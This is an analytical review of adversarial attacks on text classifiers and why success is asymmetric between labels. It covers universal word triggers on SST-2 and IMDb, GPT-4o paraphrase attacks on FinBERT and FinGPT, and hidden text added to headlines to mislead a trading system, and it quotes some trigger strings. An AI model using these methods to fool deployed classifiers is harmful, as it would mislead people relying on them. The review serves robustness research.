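Positive reviews were easier to flip in every row except the last, though with Wallace and colleagues' method the difference is too small to matter. The "random" triggers are only partly random, because Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled words and kept those that did the most damage. For positive reviews, the resulting trigger was "pointless sooooo lifeless".

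The last row shows how a weak search can exaggerate the asymmetry. The nearest-neighbour attack takes a small step along the gradient and picks the word with the closest vector. It found "above fascinates fascinating" against negative reviews but ended with "not its forefront" against positive ones, although other searches on the same classifier found "lifeless" and "sucks". Anyone who ran only this attack would report a large asymmetry towards "positive", mostly because the search got stuck.

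A second result in the same paper weakens the overall pattern. Arockiaraj and colleagues trained another SST-2 model for an experiment on retraining classifiers to resist triggers, and triggers cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 0.82 to 0.03. This 96% relative fall is as large as their best result against positive reviews. They give no figure for attacks on positive reviews with that model.

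Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, also found triggers that contained sentiment words. They used BERT to propose fluent word sequences, kept those that hurt the classifier, and tested them on reviews it had originally labelled correctly. On SST-2, the triggers flipped 80.1% of positive reviews and 74.0% of negative ones, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for Wallace and colleagues' method. The triggers used on positive reviews were shorter (six words rather than nine), so the gap between positive and negative reviews would probably have been wider at equal length.

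On long IMDb reviews, the order changed. Wallace and colleagues' method flipped 57.6% of positive reviews and 65.2% of negative ones, while Zhang and colleagues' triggers flipped 50.1% and 51.3%, which is no real difference. Allowing sentiment words therefore does not always favour the "negative" label, even with the same type of classifier and the same search.

These triggers also may not produce adversarial examples, since a reader might well call a warm review mixed if it began with "irredeemably disgusting garbage". In such cases, the experiments measure how the classifier weighs three very strong words against a sentence that contradicts them, not whether a neutral word such as "zoning" can fool it.

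### How much the word list explains

Four studies ran the same search on SST-2 with three-word triggers. They are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of word lists.

| Study | Sentiment words | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Banned | 66% | 73% |
| Song and colleagues | Banned, but some got through | 79% | 89% |
| Singla and colleagues | Banned, but some got through | 90% | 90% |
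| Arockiaraj and colleagues | Allowed | 91% | 90% |

Negative reviews were easier to flip in two studies, by Wallace and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, and the other two studies found no real difference. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from their triggers, and the two triggers they report contain none. The ban worked less well for Singla and colleagues, whose triggers included "worthless", "useless" and "enjoyable", and for Song and colleagues, whose standard search produced "vividly riveting soar" against negative reviews and "drown soggy timeout" against positive ones.

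A simple calculation shows how a word list could reverse an asymmetry. The classifier adds up word scores, like the one in the misspelling example. It gives ten positive reviews totals of +1, +2 and so on up to +10, and ten negative reviews totals of −1 down to −10. The attacker may repeat one word three times.

| Permitted words | Strongest negative word | Positive reviews flipped | Strongest positive word | Negative reviews flipped |
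|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | "lifeless", −2.9 | 8 of 10 | "captivating", +2.2 | 6 of 10 |
| No sentiment words | "timeout", −0.9 | 2 of 10 | "vitality", +1.6 | 4 of 10 |

Both rows use the same classifier and reviews. Banning sentiment words weakens the attack in both directions, but more in the direction that relied on the stronger words. For a classifier of this kind, the easier direction depends on the strongest positive and negative words still permitted, and a list that people compiled for another purpose won't necessarily leave them equally strong.

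The scores in that example are invented, and the published results can't show that real classifiers behaved the same way. None of the four studies tested the same classifier with and without the ban. Their classifiers differed in training and word vectors, and Song and colleagues further limited the permitted words to those also in their generator's vocabulary, which may have excluded names like "blutarsky". Among the three studies that used the ban, success rates from positive to negative range from 66% to 90%. That spread is wider than any gap between the two directions in the table, so differences between classifiers could easily account for the contrast. The vocabulary is a plausible cause, and I expect it to matter, but the evidence is only suggestive.

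### Triggers found on one model and tried on another

Transfer experiments give firmer evidence that the trigger itself matters, because they try different triggers on the same classifier. Song and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SST-2 alongside their LSTM and tested each model's triggers on the other. Triggers found on the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.91 points on positive reviews and 51.19 on negative ones. Triggers found on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41.26 points on positive reviews and 25.33 on negative ones.

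The LSTM was easier to push towards "positive" with triggers made for it, and towards "negative" with triggers made for BERT. The classifier and test sentences stayed the same, so a fixed bias in the LSTM towards one label cannot explain both results.

Both papers also moved triggers between datasets. The table converts Song and colleagues' figures to relative falls to make them comparable with Zhang and colleagues' success rates. Positive reviews again come first.

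| Trigger found on | Tried on | Song and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 15% / 56% | 53% / 46% |
| BERT | LSTM | 46% / 31% | 40% / 13% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 32% / 20% | 10% / 36% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 38% / 36% | 94% / 98% |

The two studies agree on which direction is easier only for triggers transferred from BERT to an LSTM. The disagreement is large in the first and third rows, but both gaps are small in the last. When Singla and colleagues moved their triggers to an ELMo classifier, the relative falls were also nearly equal, at 63% on positive reviews and 60% on negative ones.

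A trigger can succeed because its words carry a meaning that most classifiers learn, or because one classifier happens to have learned something odd about them. Only the first kind should transfer to other classifiers. If a search finds meaningful words in one direction and words that exploit one classifier's quirks in the other, the asymmetry after transfer will be quite different from the original. This explanation would fit the results, but with a single trigger per direction, it is hard to distinguish from chance.

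### Neutral words that lean to one label

"Tapping" and "comedy" express no opinion, so why should they move a sentiment score? The likeliest answer is that such words appeared more often with one label in the training data, and the classifier learned the association. Researchers usually measure it with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

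$$\text{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

Wallace and colleagues tested this on a different task, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Most of their trigger words had a PMI with the target label near the top of the whole vocabulary, and "nobody" ranked first for "contradiction". Adding "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. When they simply picked high-PMI words for "contradiction" as triggers, such as "no" and "tv", accuracy on entailment pairs fell below 4%.

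In the same experiment, the best triggers lowered accuracy on entailment pairs by about 89 points but on contradiction pairs by only 8 to 19, and they almost never produced the label "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognise entailment by how many words the two sentences share. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap, because it is the same for every pair. If they are right, this limit on the permitted edit explains why the attack was weak in the direction of entailment.

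For sentiment, the most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who counted how often their trigger words occurred with the target label in SST-2. "Appears" did so 11 times out of 11, and "Lawrence" 11 out of 12. Words with such counts need not express an opinion of a film. A word that occurs five times has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring only in one of two equal classes, so a vocabulary of 17,356 words will contain many one-sided words by chance. Gradient search is good at finding such rare words. Song and colleagues calculate that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur 14 times on average in the training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of an ordinary review.

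These associations explain only part of the success. Li and colleagues tried the five words with the highest PMI as triggers, one at a time. These words flipped 10% to 20% of reviews for an LSTM, 10% to 50% for a convolutional network (which looks for short word patterns), and none for a model based on self-attention, the mechanism inside BERT. But a gradient search flipped 43% of reviews for a self-attention model, using words that mostly weren't associated with the target label. For example, "mess" occurred with that label only 1 time in 30.

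In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) came across a much larger imbalance in Amazon reviews while training a language model to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment. They rewarded the model when a fixed classifier output the new label, and it learned to swap in nouns instead of changing the opinion. It used "game" 291 times in its rewrites of 500 positive reviews. In one, a beef bolognese made "in the oven" became one made "in the game", but it still "turned out wonderfully". In the training data, "game" occurs 58 times in positive reviews and 7,548 times in negative ones. "Phone" is more common in positive reviews, with 8,947 occurrences compared with 2,742 in negative ones.

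The two classes are almost the same size here (277,000 and 279,000 reviews), but the neutral words available to an attacker differ greatly in their effect. In a naive Bayes classifier, one occurrence of "game" would multiply the odds of "negative" by about 130, while one occurrence of "phone" would multiply the odds of "positive" by about 3.3. It would take about four occurrences of "phone" to match one of "game". An attacker limited to those two words would therefore find it much easier to produce a "negative" label, and a ban on sentiment words would not change that. Liu and colleagues did not compare success in the two directions, and a real attacker could look for words that raise the odds of "positive" by more.

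## Why do rewordings of financial news often end in the neutral label?

Classifiers for financial news usually have a third label, "neutral", for sentences that give an investor no reason to expect a share price to move. In the best-documented attack on such classifiers, a language model rewords whole sentences. One of the two classifiers attacked mostly changed its label from "positive" to "neutral", and much less often to "negative". This may be partly because good financial news often depends on a single word, such as "rose".

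### Why three labels need a table

When there are three labels, a transition table shows where the flipped texts end up, which a success rate for each class does not. The table has a row for each starting label and gives the share of its texts that end in each label. The figures here are invented.

| Label before | Positive after | Neutral after | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60% | 35% | 5% |
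| Neutral | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Negative | 5% | 20% | 75% |

The attack changes the label of 40% of the positive sentences and 25% of the negative ones. This difference comes entirely from sentences that become neutral, which are 35% of the positive sentences and 20% of the negative ones. The other 5% in each group switch to the opposite label, so good news turns into bad news no more easily than the reverse.

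The total number of neutral labels can also stay almost the same when many sentences change label. With 300 positive, 600 neutral and 100 negative sentences, 125 would move into "neutral" and 120 would move out of it, so the total would rise by only five.

### How the paraphrase attack works

Leippold and Turetken (2024) attacked two financial classifiers in *Battle of Transformers*. FinBERT is a version of BERT adapted to financial text, and FinGPT is a language model trained on a broader range of financial tasks. The method first appeared in Can Türetken's 2024 master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, and a journal version followed in 2026. The steps and results by class below come from *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, Johnsen's review of the journal version.

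GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence. Each paraphrase $x'$ of a sentence $x$ then gets the score

$$R(x')=\frac{\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{GPT-4o}}(x,x')}{\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{target}}(x,x')},$$

where each similarity compares the two sentences' representations in one model. A paraphrase with similarities of 0.95 in GPT-4o and 0.50 in the target scores 1.9. One with 0.98 and 0.93 scores only 1.05, although GPT-4o rates it as closer to the original. The attack takes the highest scorers, asks GPT-4o to confirm that the sentiment is unchanged, and tries up to three of them on the target.

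Leippold and Turetken call this a white-box attack, meaning one that uses the model's internals, while Johnsen calls it black-box because it needs no gradients. But it needs the target's representations, so in this form it would not work against a service that returns only labels.

The score uses no label and rewards any large movement of the representation, so the attacker's objective does not favour "neutral" the way a targeted search would. GPT-4o's paraphrases might still favour it if they drop words like "rose" more often than they add them.

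### Where the reworded sentences went

The attack used Financial PhraseBank (about 4,800 sentences from financial news), a collection of financial tweets, and a set of headlines called SEntFiN. On PhraseBank, it changed FinBERT's label for 30% of sentences and FinGPT's for 22%. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% for FinBERT and from 99.2% to 78.5% for FinGPT. The attack changed FinBERT's label for 54% of the tweets and 50% of the headlines, and FinGPT's for a little over 40% of each.

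According to Johnsen, FinGPT's labels changed most often from "positive" to "neutral" on all three datasets. This happened to 35% of positive predictions on the tweets and 36% on the headlines, while less than 11% changed directly to "negative". FinBERT's changes between "positive" and "neutral" were roughly balanced, and more than 20% on PhraseBank went from "positive" to "negative".

Johnsen does not say what that 20% is a share of, but the answer makes little difference. If it is a share of all flips, it is 6% of all sentences (20% of 30%). Positive sentences make up a little over a quarter of PhraseBank, so 6% of all sentences is 21% to 24% of the positive ones.

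For a fund that buys on good news and sells on bad, a move to "neutral" removes the signal, while a move to "negative" reverses it, so the two errors have very different costs. Johnsen argues that this makes FinGPT safer than its overall flip rate suggests. The thesis partly captures the difference with mean absolute error, which reached 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If the labels are coded as −1, 0 and +1, confusing "positive" with "negative" counts twice as much as confusing either with "neutral". But the measure ignores the direction of errors, so it can't reveal an asymmetry.

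These percentages measure changes from the model's original predictions, not from the true labels. This hardly matters on PhraseBank, where both models began with almost every label right, but it could matter a lot on the other datasets. Klement reports in *tripping up sentiment indicators* that the attack typically changed about 40% of labels but reduced accuracy by only about 20%. If every flip had started from a correct label, accuracy would have fallen by 40 points. At least a quarter of the flips must therefore have started from a wrong label, and some of those may have corrected it. Some of the tweets that FinGPT moved from "positive" to "neutral" could be neutral tweets that it had first mislabeled.

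### Direction words and shrinking losses

Film reviews express much of their sentiment through adjectives such as "dreadful", while financial news relies more on verbs of direction. In *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) built PhraseBank by asking 16 people with a background in finance or business to label sentences from an investor's point of view. They explain that "profit was 10 million" is neutral, whereas a statement that profit increased is positive.

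A paraphrase can report a rise in profit without the verb "rose", for example by giving last year's figure and then stating that profit "reached" this year's figure. A reader compares the two numbers and sees an improvement, but Johnsen reports that both classifiers often fail to make the comparison. Without "rose", the sentence resembles the plain statements of fact that annotators label neutral. The classifiers may therefore choose "neutral" because similar sentences in their training data usually had that label, which is a more specific reason than "neutral" being the default for texts with little usable evidence.

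That can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't fit Johnsen's opening example. The original says that operating profit "rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million". The paraphrase says that it "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", and a classifier can label it neutral. The paraphrase has two direction words where the original had one, but it lacks the "10 percent" and perhaps the exact phrasing that the model learned.

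Rewording sentences about losses causes a different failure. FinBERT correctly labels a sentence "positive" when it states that a company "narrowed its net loss", but changes the label to "negative" if the paraphrase uses "fell" or "dropped" to describe the loss.

A classifier that adds up fixed word scores can't avoid errors of this kind. Let $p$, $l$, $r$ and $f$ be the scores of "profit", "loss", "rose" and "fell", and let $b$ be the starting score. To get the two pieces of good news right, the classifier needs

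$$p+r+b>0\quad\text{and}\quad l+f+b>0.$$

To get the two pieces of bad news right, it needs

$$p+f+b<0\quad\text{and}\quad l+r+b<0.$$

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives $p+l+r+f+2b>0$, and adding the second pair gives $p+l+r+f+2b<0$, so no set of scores satisfies all four. A neural network can learn how the words combine, but it can classify many sentences correctly without doing so. Malo and colleagues' dictionary lists 252 financial terms for which an increase is good news and only 95 for which it is bad, so treating "fell" as a bad word will often give the right answer.

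This weakness probably makes it easier for rewording to turn good news into "negative" than bad news into "positive". "Loss fell" contains two words that usually accompany bad news, while "loss rose" contains one that usually accompanies bad news and one that usually accompanies good news. A classifier that relies on single words would therefore label shrinking losses negative with high confidence, but have low confidence about growing ones. Johnsen's examples fit this pattern, but they don't show how often each error occurs.

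"Fall" can also cause FinBERT to make errors when nothing is falling. A forecast that sales will "be between" two figures is neutral, but FinBERT labels it negative when it is paraphrased with "fall between". Neither this error nor the one with losses ends in the neutral label, which may be why FinBERT's results are more mixed.

### Is there a neutral bias?

Johnsen reports that the journal article describes FinGPT's pattern as a neutral bias. The description is fair but does not explain where the bias comes from. An obvious possible cause is data with too many neutral examples. The PhraseBank figures below cover the whole dataset, and the figures for the headlines come from *SEntFiN 1.0* (Sinha, Kedas and colleagues, 2023).

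| Dataset | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 28.1% | 59.4% | 12.4% |
| SEntFiN | 35.2% | 38.3% | 26.5% |

The mix of labels in the test data can't explain FinGPT's 36% rate on SEntFiN. That rate covers only sentences that start as "positive", so adding neutral sentences to the test set would not raise it. SEntFiN is also fairly balanced, and FinGPT's rate on the tweets was almost the same.

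Training data could still matter, since a model trained mostly on neutral examples may favour that label when its prediction is uncertain. But neutral-heavy data is not enough to produce FinGPT's pattern. FinBERT learned its labels from PhraseBank, where neutral sentences outnumber positive ones by about two to one, yet Johnsen describes it as the model without the strong pull towards "neutral". Johnsen suggests that FinGPT's broader training made it default to "neutral" when familiar cues disappear, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to test that idea.

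FinBERT may lean towards "neutral" more than "roughly balanced" implies. PhraseBank has about half as many positive sentences as neutral ones, so if equal numbers flipped each way between the two labels, the positive sentences flipped at about twice the rate. If "roughly balanced" instead means that the rates were equal, there was no such lean.

The choice of measure also matters for errors made without an attack. In Johnsen's *Nine Pounds of Ore for an Ounce of Gold*, FinBERT labelled about 1,200 unaltered news articles, with labels from the language model Claude as the reference. It labelled 44 of the 106 positive or negative articles neutral (41.5%) and 193 of the 1,093 neutral articles positive or negative (17.7%). The error rate was therefore higher towards neutral, but more errors went the other way, and FinBERT used the neutral label less often than Claude did (944 times against 1,093).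 Some of the apparent bias towards neutral under attack may already be present without one.

People also find the border between "positive" and "neutral" hard to place. On 150 sentences that all 16 annotators labelled, pairs of annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative, 94.2% when separating negative from neutral, and only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of distinguishing actual good news from routine company "glitter".

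A small change of wording could also change the sentiment of a borderline sentence for a human reader, in which case the flip is not an adversarial example. GPT-4o both writes the paraphrases and checks their sentiment, so it may miss such a change. In SEntFiN, 1,233 of the 10,753 headlines express conflicting sentiments about different companies, and "neutral" is not clearly wrong as a single label for such a headline.

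A blurred border between "positive" and "neutral" would produce many flips in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why FinGPT moves mainly towards "neutral". The loss of direction words can, because a positive sentence looks neutral without them, while a neutral sentence looks positive only if GPT-4o adds a direction that the original did not state. I find this explanation the most convincing, though if it is right, negative sentences should drift to "neutral" as well. Johnsen gives no rates for negative sentences, so the review cannot settle whether good news is easier to neutralise than bad news.

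### Attacks on one class only

In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) attacked an older kind of financial classifier, which counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2024), he used GPT-3 to replace negative words with synonyms. The working-paper version, also titled *Sentiment Spin* (2023), reports a success rate close to 99% on the negative sentences in PhraseBank.

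If a sentence counts as negative because it contains one listed word, replacing that word with an unlisted synonym brings the count to zero. A method that treats zero as neutral will then change the label to "neutral". Imbalanced training data can't explain this change, because the method has no training data.

The 99% success rate covers only negative sentences, so, like the triggers tested in one direction only, it doesn't show whether the attack is asymmetric. The same trick should also work on listed positive words, and the gap could range from 99 points in favour of flipping negative sentences to about one point in favour of flipping positive ones. Longer lists leave an attacker fewer unlisted synonyms, and Malo and colleagues' dictionary has about twice as many general negative entries as positive ones (5,951 against 2,933). With a dictionary like that, positive sentences might even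 be easier to flip.

Leippold also found that context-aware classifiers, such as FinBERT, remained robust. Later results show that this robustness depended on the attack. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used the GPT-4o method to generate paraphrases of 185 PhraseBank sentences and varied how many they tried. Trying four paraphrases per sentence flipped FinBERT's label on about 11% of the sentences, trying 25 flipped it on 31%, and trying every available paraphrase flipped it on 39%. A low success rate in one direction may likewise mean only that the search was too short.

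Some attackers have a reason to test only one direction. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes an attack meant to make an automated trading system lose money. The researchers made good news look bad by adding text to headlines that was invisible to human readers, such as a clause about "severe losses and layoffs". FinBERT misread 67% of the altered headlines.

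## How far does class imbalance in the training data explain the asymmetry?

Training mostly on positive reviews can bias a classifier towards predicting "positive" for ambiguous text, so a small edit can turn a negative review positive more easily than the reverse. The effect can be large when one class is several times bigger than the other. But most standard sentiment datasets have equal or nearly equal numbers of each label, and attacks on classifiers trained on them can still succeed more easily in one direction.

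### How unequal classes move the threshold

Suppose a classifier reduces each text to one number, $x$. For positive texts, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1. For negative texts, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is also 1. Let $\pi$ be the share of training texts that are positive. To make as few errors as possible, the classifier should answer "positive" whenever a text with that score is at least as likely to be positive as negative:

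$$\pi\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}\ \ge\ (1-\pi)\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and cancelling the squared terms gives

$$2x+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\ge 0,\quad\text{so}\quad x\ge t=-\tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The threshold $t$ is 0 when the classes are equal in size and −½ ln 4, or about −0.69, when 80% of the texts are positive. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rule for data with any number of dimensions. A network that outputs probabilities can keep its usual threshold of 0.5, because the logarithm of the class ratio acts as a constant added to every text's score.

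Now let an attacker move $x$ by up to 0.5 in either direction. The attack flips a correctly labelled positive text if its score lies between −0.69 and −0.19, and a correctly labelled negative text if its score lies between −1.19 and −0.69. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, the two success rates are

$$r_{\text{pos}}=\frac{\Phi(-1.193)-\Phi(-1.693)}{1-\Phi(-1.693)}=\frac{0.116-0.045}{0.955}\approx 7.5\%$$

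$$r_{\text{neg}}=\frac{\Phi(0.307)-\Phi(-0.193)}{\Phi(0.307)}=\frac{0.621-0.423}{0.621}\approx 32\%.$$

If the training classes were equal in size, both flip rates would be about 18%. The imbalance has made negative texts four times as easy to flip as positive ones, even though the texts are symmetrical and the edits are the same size.

The gap depends on how well the classifier separates the classes. If the means were +2 and −2, the threshold would move only to −0.35, and the same edit would flip 2.3% of positive texts and 7.9% of negative ones. The class ratio adds a fixed amount of evidence, so it matters less when the text provides strong evidence.

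A shifted threshold also makes clean accuracy differ between the classes. In the first example, the classifier labels 95.5% of positive texts correctly but only 62.1% of negative ones. If imbalance explains an asymmetry, the class that is easier to flip should usually have lower accuracy before the attack. Lower accuracy doesn't prove that imbalance is the cause, since other things can lower a class's accuracy.

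### Training data, test data and pretraining text

Imbalance in the training data changes the class-conditional success rates by moving the threshold. An imbalanced test set changes the flip share but not those rates, as in the earlier example with 900 positive and 100 negative texts.

If a test set of 1,000 texts has the same 80/20 mix as the training data, the attack above flips about 57 positive texts and 39 negative ones.

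Very small edits would flip almost equal numbers of texts in each direction. At the best threshold, a text is equally likely to belong to either class, so there are as many positive texts just above it as negative texts just below it. The flip rates can therefore differ greatly even when the numbers of flips are equal.

The third possible source of imbalance is pretraining text, the general text a language model learns from before it is trained to label reviews. If praise is more common than complaint there, or appears in more varied contexts, the model might represent the two differently even when its labelled examples are balanced. This is plausible, but none of the sentiment attack studies covered here measured it. It could matter most for models that classify from a prompt, because they may have had no sentiment training set with labels to count.

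Equal numbers of labels also don't guarantee that individual words are balanced, as "game" in Liu and colleagues' Amazon reviews shows.

### How balanced are the sentiment datasets?

IMDb has 50,000 film reviews, split evenly between the labels, according to *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (2019). A rating of 4 or lower counts as negative and 7 or higher as positive. The standard two-label versions of the Yelp and Amazon reviews are balanced by design, with 280,000 training reviews per label for Yelp and 1.8 million for Amazon, according to the notes published with them. SST-2 is close to balanced, and only Financial PhraseBank is heavily imbalanced.

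| Dataset | Class proportions | Easier direction under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 sentences | 52% positive, 48% negative | Differs between studies |
| IMDb | 50% each | Differs between studies |
| Yelp, two labels | 50% each | Unknown: no rates for both directions |
| Amazon, two labels | 50% each | Unknown: no rates for both directions |
| Financial PhraseBank | 59% neutral, 28% positive, 12% negative | Differs between models; no rates for negative sentences |

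The clearest evidence that asymmetry can arise without class imbalance comes from IMDb, which has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Song and colleagues trained an LSTM on it that correctly classified 89.75% of positive reviews and 89.85% of negative ones, so its clean accuracy shows no sign of a shifted threshold. Yet positive reviews were easier to flip with triggers transferred from SST-2. Zhang, Shao and colleagues found the opposite using Wallace and colleagues' method, with negative IMDb reviews easier to flip. The class ratio can't explain either result.

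The class imbalance in SST-2 is small. With the sentence counts given earlier, the threshold formula moves the threshold to −0.04. In the worked example, an edit of 0.5 would then flip 17.0% of positive texts and 18.6% of negative ones, and no size of edit would produce a gap of more than three points. The gaps in Song and colleagues' gradient attacks on their SST-2 classifier were larger, at 6 to 24 points.

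But SST also labels the phrases inside each sentence, and some classifiers train on those too. The version of SST-2 in GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, has 37,569 positive and 29,780 negative training examples, many of them phrases. In the same model, this 56% positive share could produce a gap of up to about 7.5 points. Imbalance could then explain the smallest of the observed gaps but not the largest.

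Clean accuracy doesn't reliably show which direction is easier to attack on SST-2 either. Wallace and colleagues' classifier was almost equally accurate on both classes but was easier to push towards "positive". Singla and colleagues' classifier was far more accurate on positive reviews than on negative ones but showed no asymmetry.

The class imbalance in Financial PhraseBank is large enough to matter. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) reports that of the 2,264 sentences on which all annotators agreed, 61% are neutral, 25% positive and 13% negative, so the imbalance doesn't come from the sentences that annotators found difficult.

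We can estimate the effect of the proportions in the table alone by placing negative, neutral and positive sentences on one line, with means of −2, 0 and +2. An edit that shifts a sentence by 0.5 along this line would turn 25% of correctly labelled positive sentences neutral and 12% of neutral ones positive. It would turn 34% of negative sentences neutral and 7% of neutral ones negative. If imbalance were the main cause of the asymmetry, negative sentences should therefore turn neutral even more easily than positive ones. Johnsen's review does not give the rates needed to check this.

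FinBERT's changes between "positive" and "neutral" were roughly balanced, which fits the threshold model if Johnsen means that equal numbers of sentences changed in each direction. FinGPT's strong shift from "positive" to "neutral" must have some further cause, such as the loss of direction words.

### What happens when training includes attacks?

Adversarial training is a common defence in which the developer attacks the training examples and trains the classifier on the altered versions. In theory, this makes the effect of unequal classes worse. Dobriban and colleagues prove that when an attacker can move each example by a distance $\varepsilon$, the best classifier behaves as if the class means were closer together by $\varepsilon$ on each side. In the one-dimensional example, the threshold becomes

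$$t_{\text{robust}}=-\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With 80% positive texts and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it moves from −0.69 to −1.39. The table shows the effect on each class for an edit of 0.5.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive texts correct before attack | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| Positive texts flipped | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Negative texts correct before attack | 62.1% | 35.0% |
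| Negative texts flipped | 32% | 46% |

The training raises overall accuracy under attack from 79% to 81%, as intended, but only the larger class benefits. When the classes are equal in size, the ordinary and robust thresholds are the same, so the defence creates no asymmetry in this model.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) reports a similar result for data with correlated features. Adversarial training reduces the weight on the evidence but leaves the constant for the class ratio, $\tfrac12\ln(\pi_+/\pi_-)$, unchanged, so the constant has relatively more influence on the prediction.

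With three classes, the change can be abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with 35% of the data in each outer class and 30% in the middle one, where a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than one that does. A sentiment model with a slightly smaller neutral class could in principle stop predicting neutral altogether, although the classes in the example are much simpler than real text.

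Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, derive the smaller class's error under attack for $n$ independent features with means of $+\eta$ and $-\eta$. If the larger class is $r$ times as big, the errors after ordinary and adversarial training are

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt n(\eta-\varepsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,\eta}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt n(\eta-\varepsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n(\eta-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

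The second error is always larger when $r>1$, because its last term has a smaller denominator. The last term of each error shrinks as $n$ grows, so class imbalance should have less effect on a text with many independent clues.

The experiments that tested this theory used images, not text. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after removing images from some classes until the largest was 50 times the size of the smallest. With standard adversarial training, accuracy on the smallest class was 12.7% without an attack and 1.0% under attack. The attack flipped about 92% of the images in that class that the model had labelled correctly, compared with 44% over all classes. Under a weak attack, a model with ordinary training was more robust on the smallest class than one with adversarial training.

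In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the class ratio on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The flip rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy they report before and during an attack. "Smaller classes" are the 80% of classes with the fewest training images.

| Dataset | Largest to smallest class | Clean accuracy, smaller classes | Flipped, smaller classes | Flipped, all classes |
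|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 to 1 | 68.9% | 65% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 to 1 | 40.5% | 73% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 to 1 | 46.0% | 61% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 to 1 | 26.5% | 65% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, greater imbalance made the smaller classes easier to flip relative to the average. On CIFAR-100, it mostly caused the model to make errors before the attack began, and the flip rates of the smaller classes stayed close to the average. Accuracy under attack, the usual measure in this field, combines the two effects. Some classes are also harder to recognise than others, so the change between rows is better evidence of the effect of imbalance than the gap within a row.

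The proposed remedy, RobustLT, uses larger perturbations on rare classes during training and smaller ones on common classes. This moves the altered rare-class examples closer to the common class, which pushes the boundary back. For two classes with means of +2 and −2 and four times as many positive examples, the paper's formula puts the threshold at 0 if training moves positive examples by 0.2 and negative ones by about 1.32. With means of +1 and −1, no ordinary perturbation sizes can do this, even if training leaves the positive examples unaltered.

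*Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) proves that unequal perturbation limits can shift errors from one class to the other. Its training method also allows some examples to move away from the decision boundary, which extends the range of possible corrections.

RobustLT lowered the flip rate for the smaller CIFAR-10 classes from 73% to 67% at a class imbalance of 100 to 1. When added to a method that already corrected for class size, it lowered the rate from 63% to 53% but reduced overall clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. These were also image experiments. Perturbation size has no exact equivalent for text, where an attacker swaps whole words and one swap can move the score much further than another.

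### The case for imbalance and the case against it

The best evidence from text comes from topic labels. In *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, Qaraei and Babbar (2021) attacked models that choose a few tags for each document from more than 13,000. They used BERT to suggest replacement words and tried to push one correct tag out of the model's top five. In one case, changing "executives" to "companies" removed the tag "shorthand" from an article about shorthand.

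Qaraei and Babbar found that the attack success rate was more than 30 percentage points higher for the rarest tags than for the most common ones, with both models and both datasets. Low clean accuracy on rare tags can't explain this gap, because they attacked only tags that the model had first predicted correctly. When they retrained the models to give rare tags more weight, success against the rarest tags fell by 10 to 40 points. The texts were the same, so this is good evidence that the effective class balance affects robustness.

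These results are weak evidence about sentiment classifiers. The most common tags occur in thousands of times as many documents as the rarest, and predicting a rare tag may depend on one or two specialised words for which the model has seen few alternatives. A sentiment classifier trained on a 60/40 split has plenty of examples of both labels, so the shifted threshold is the more relevant mechanism, and its effect should be modest.

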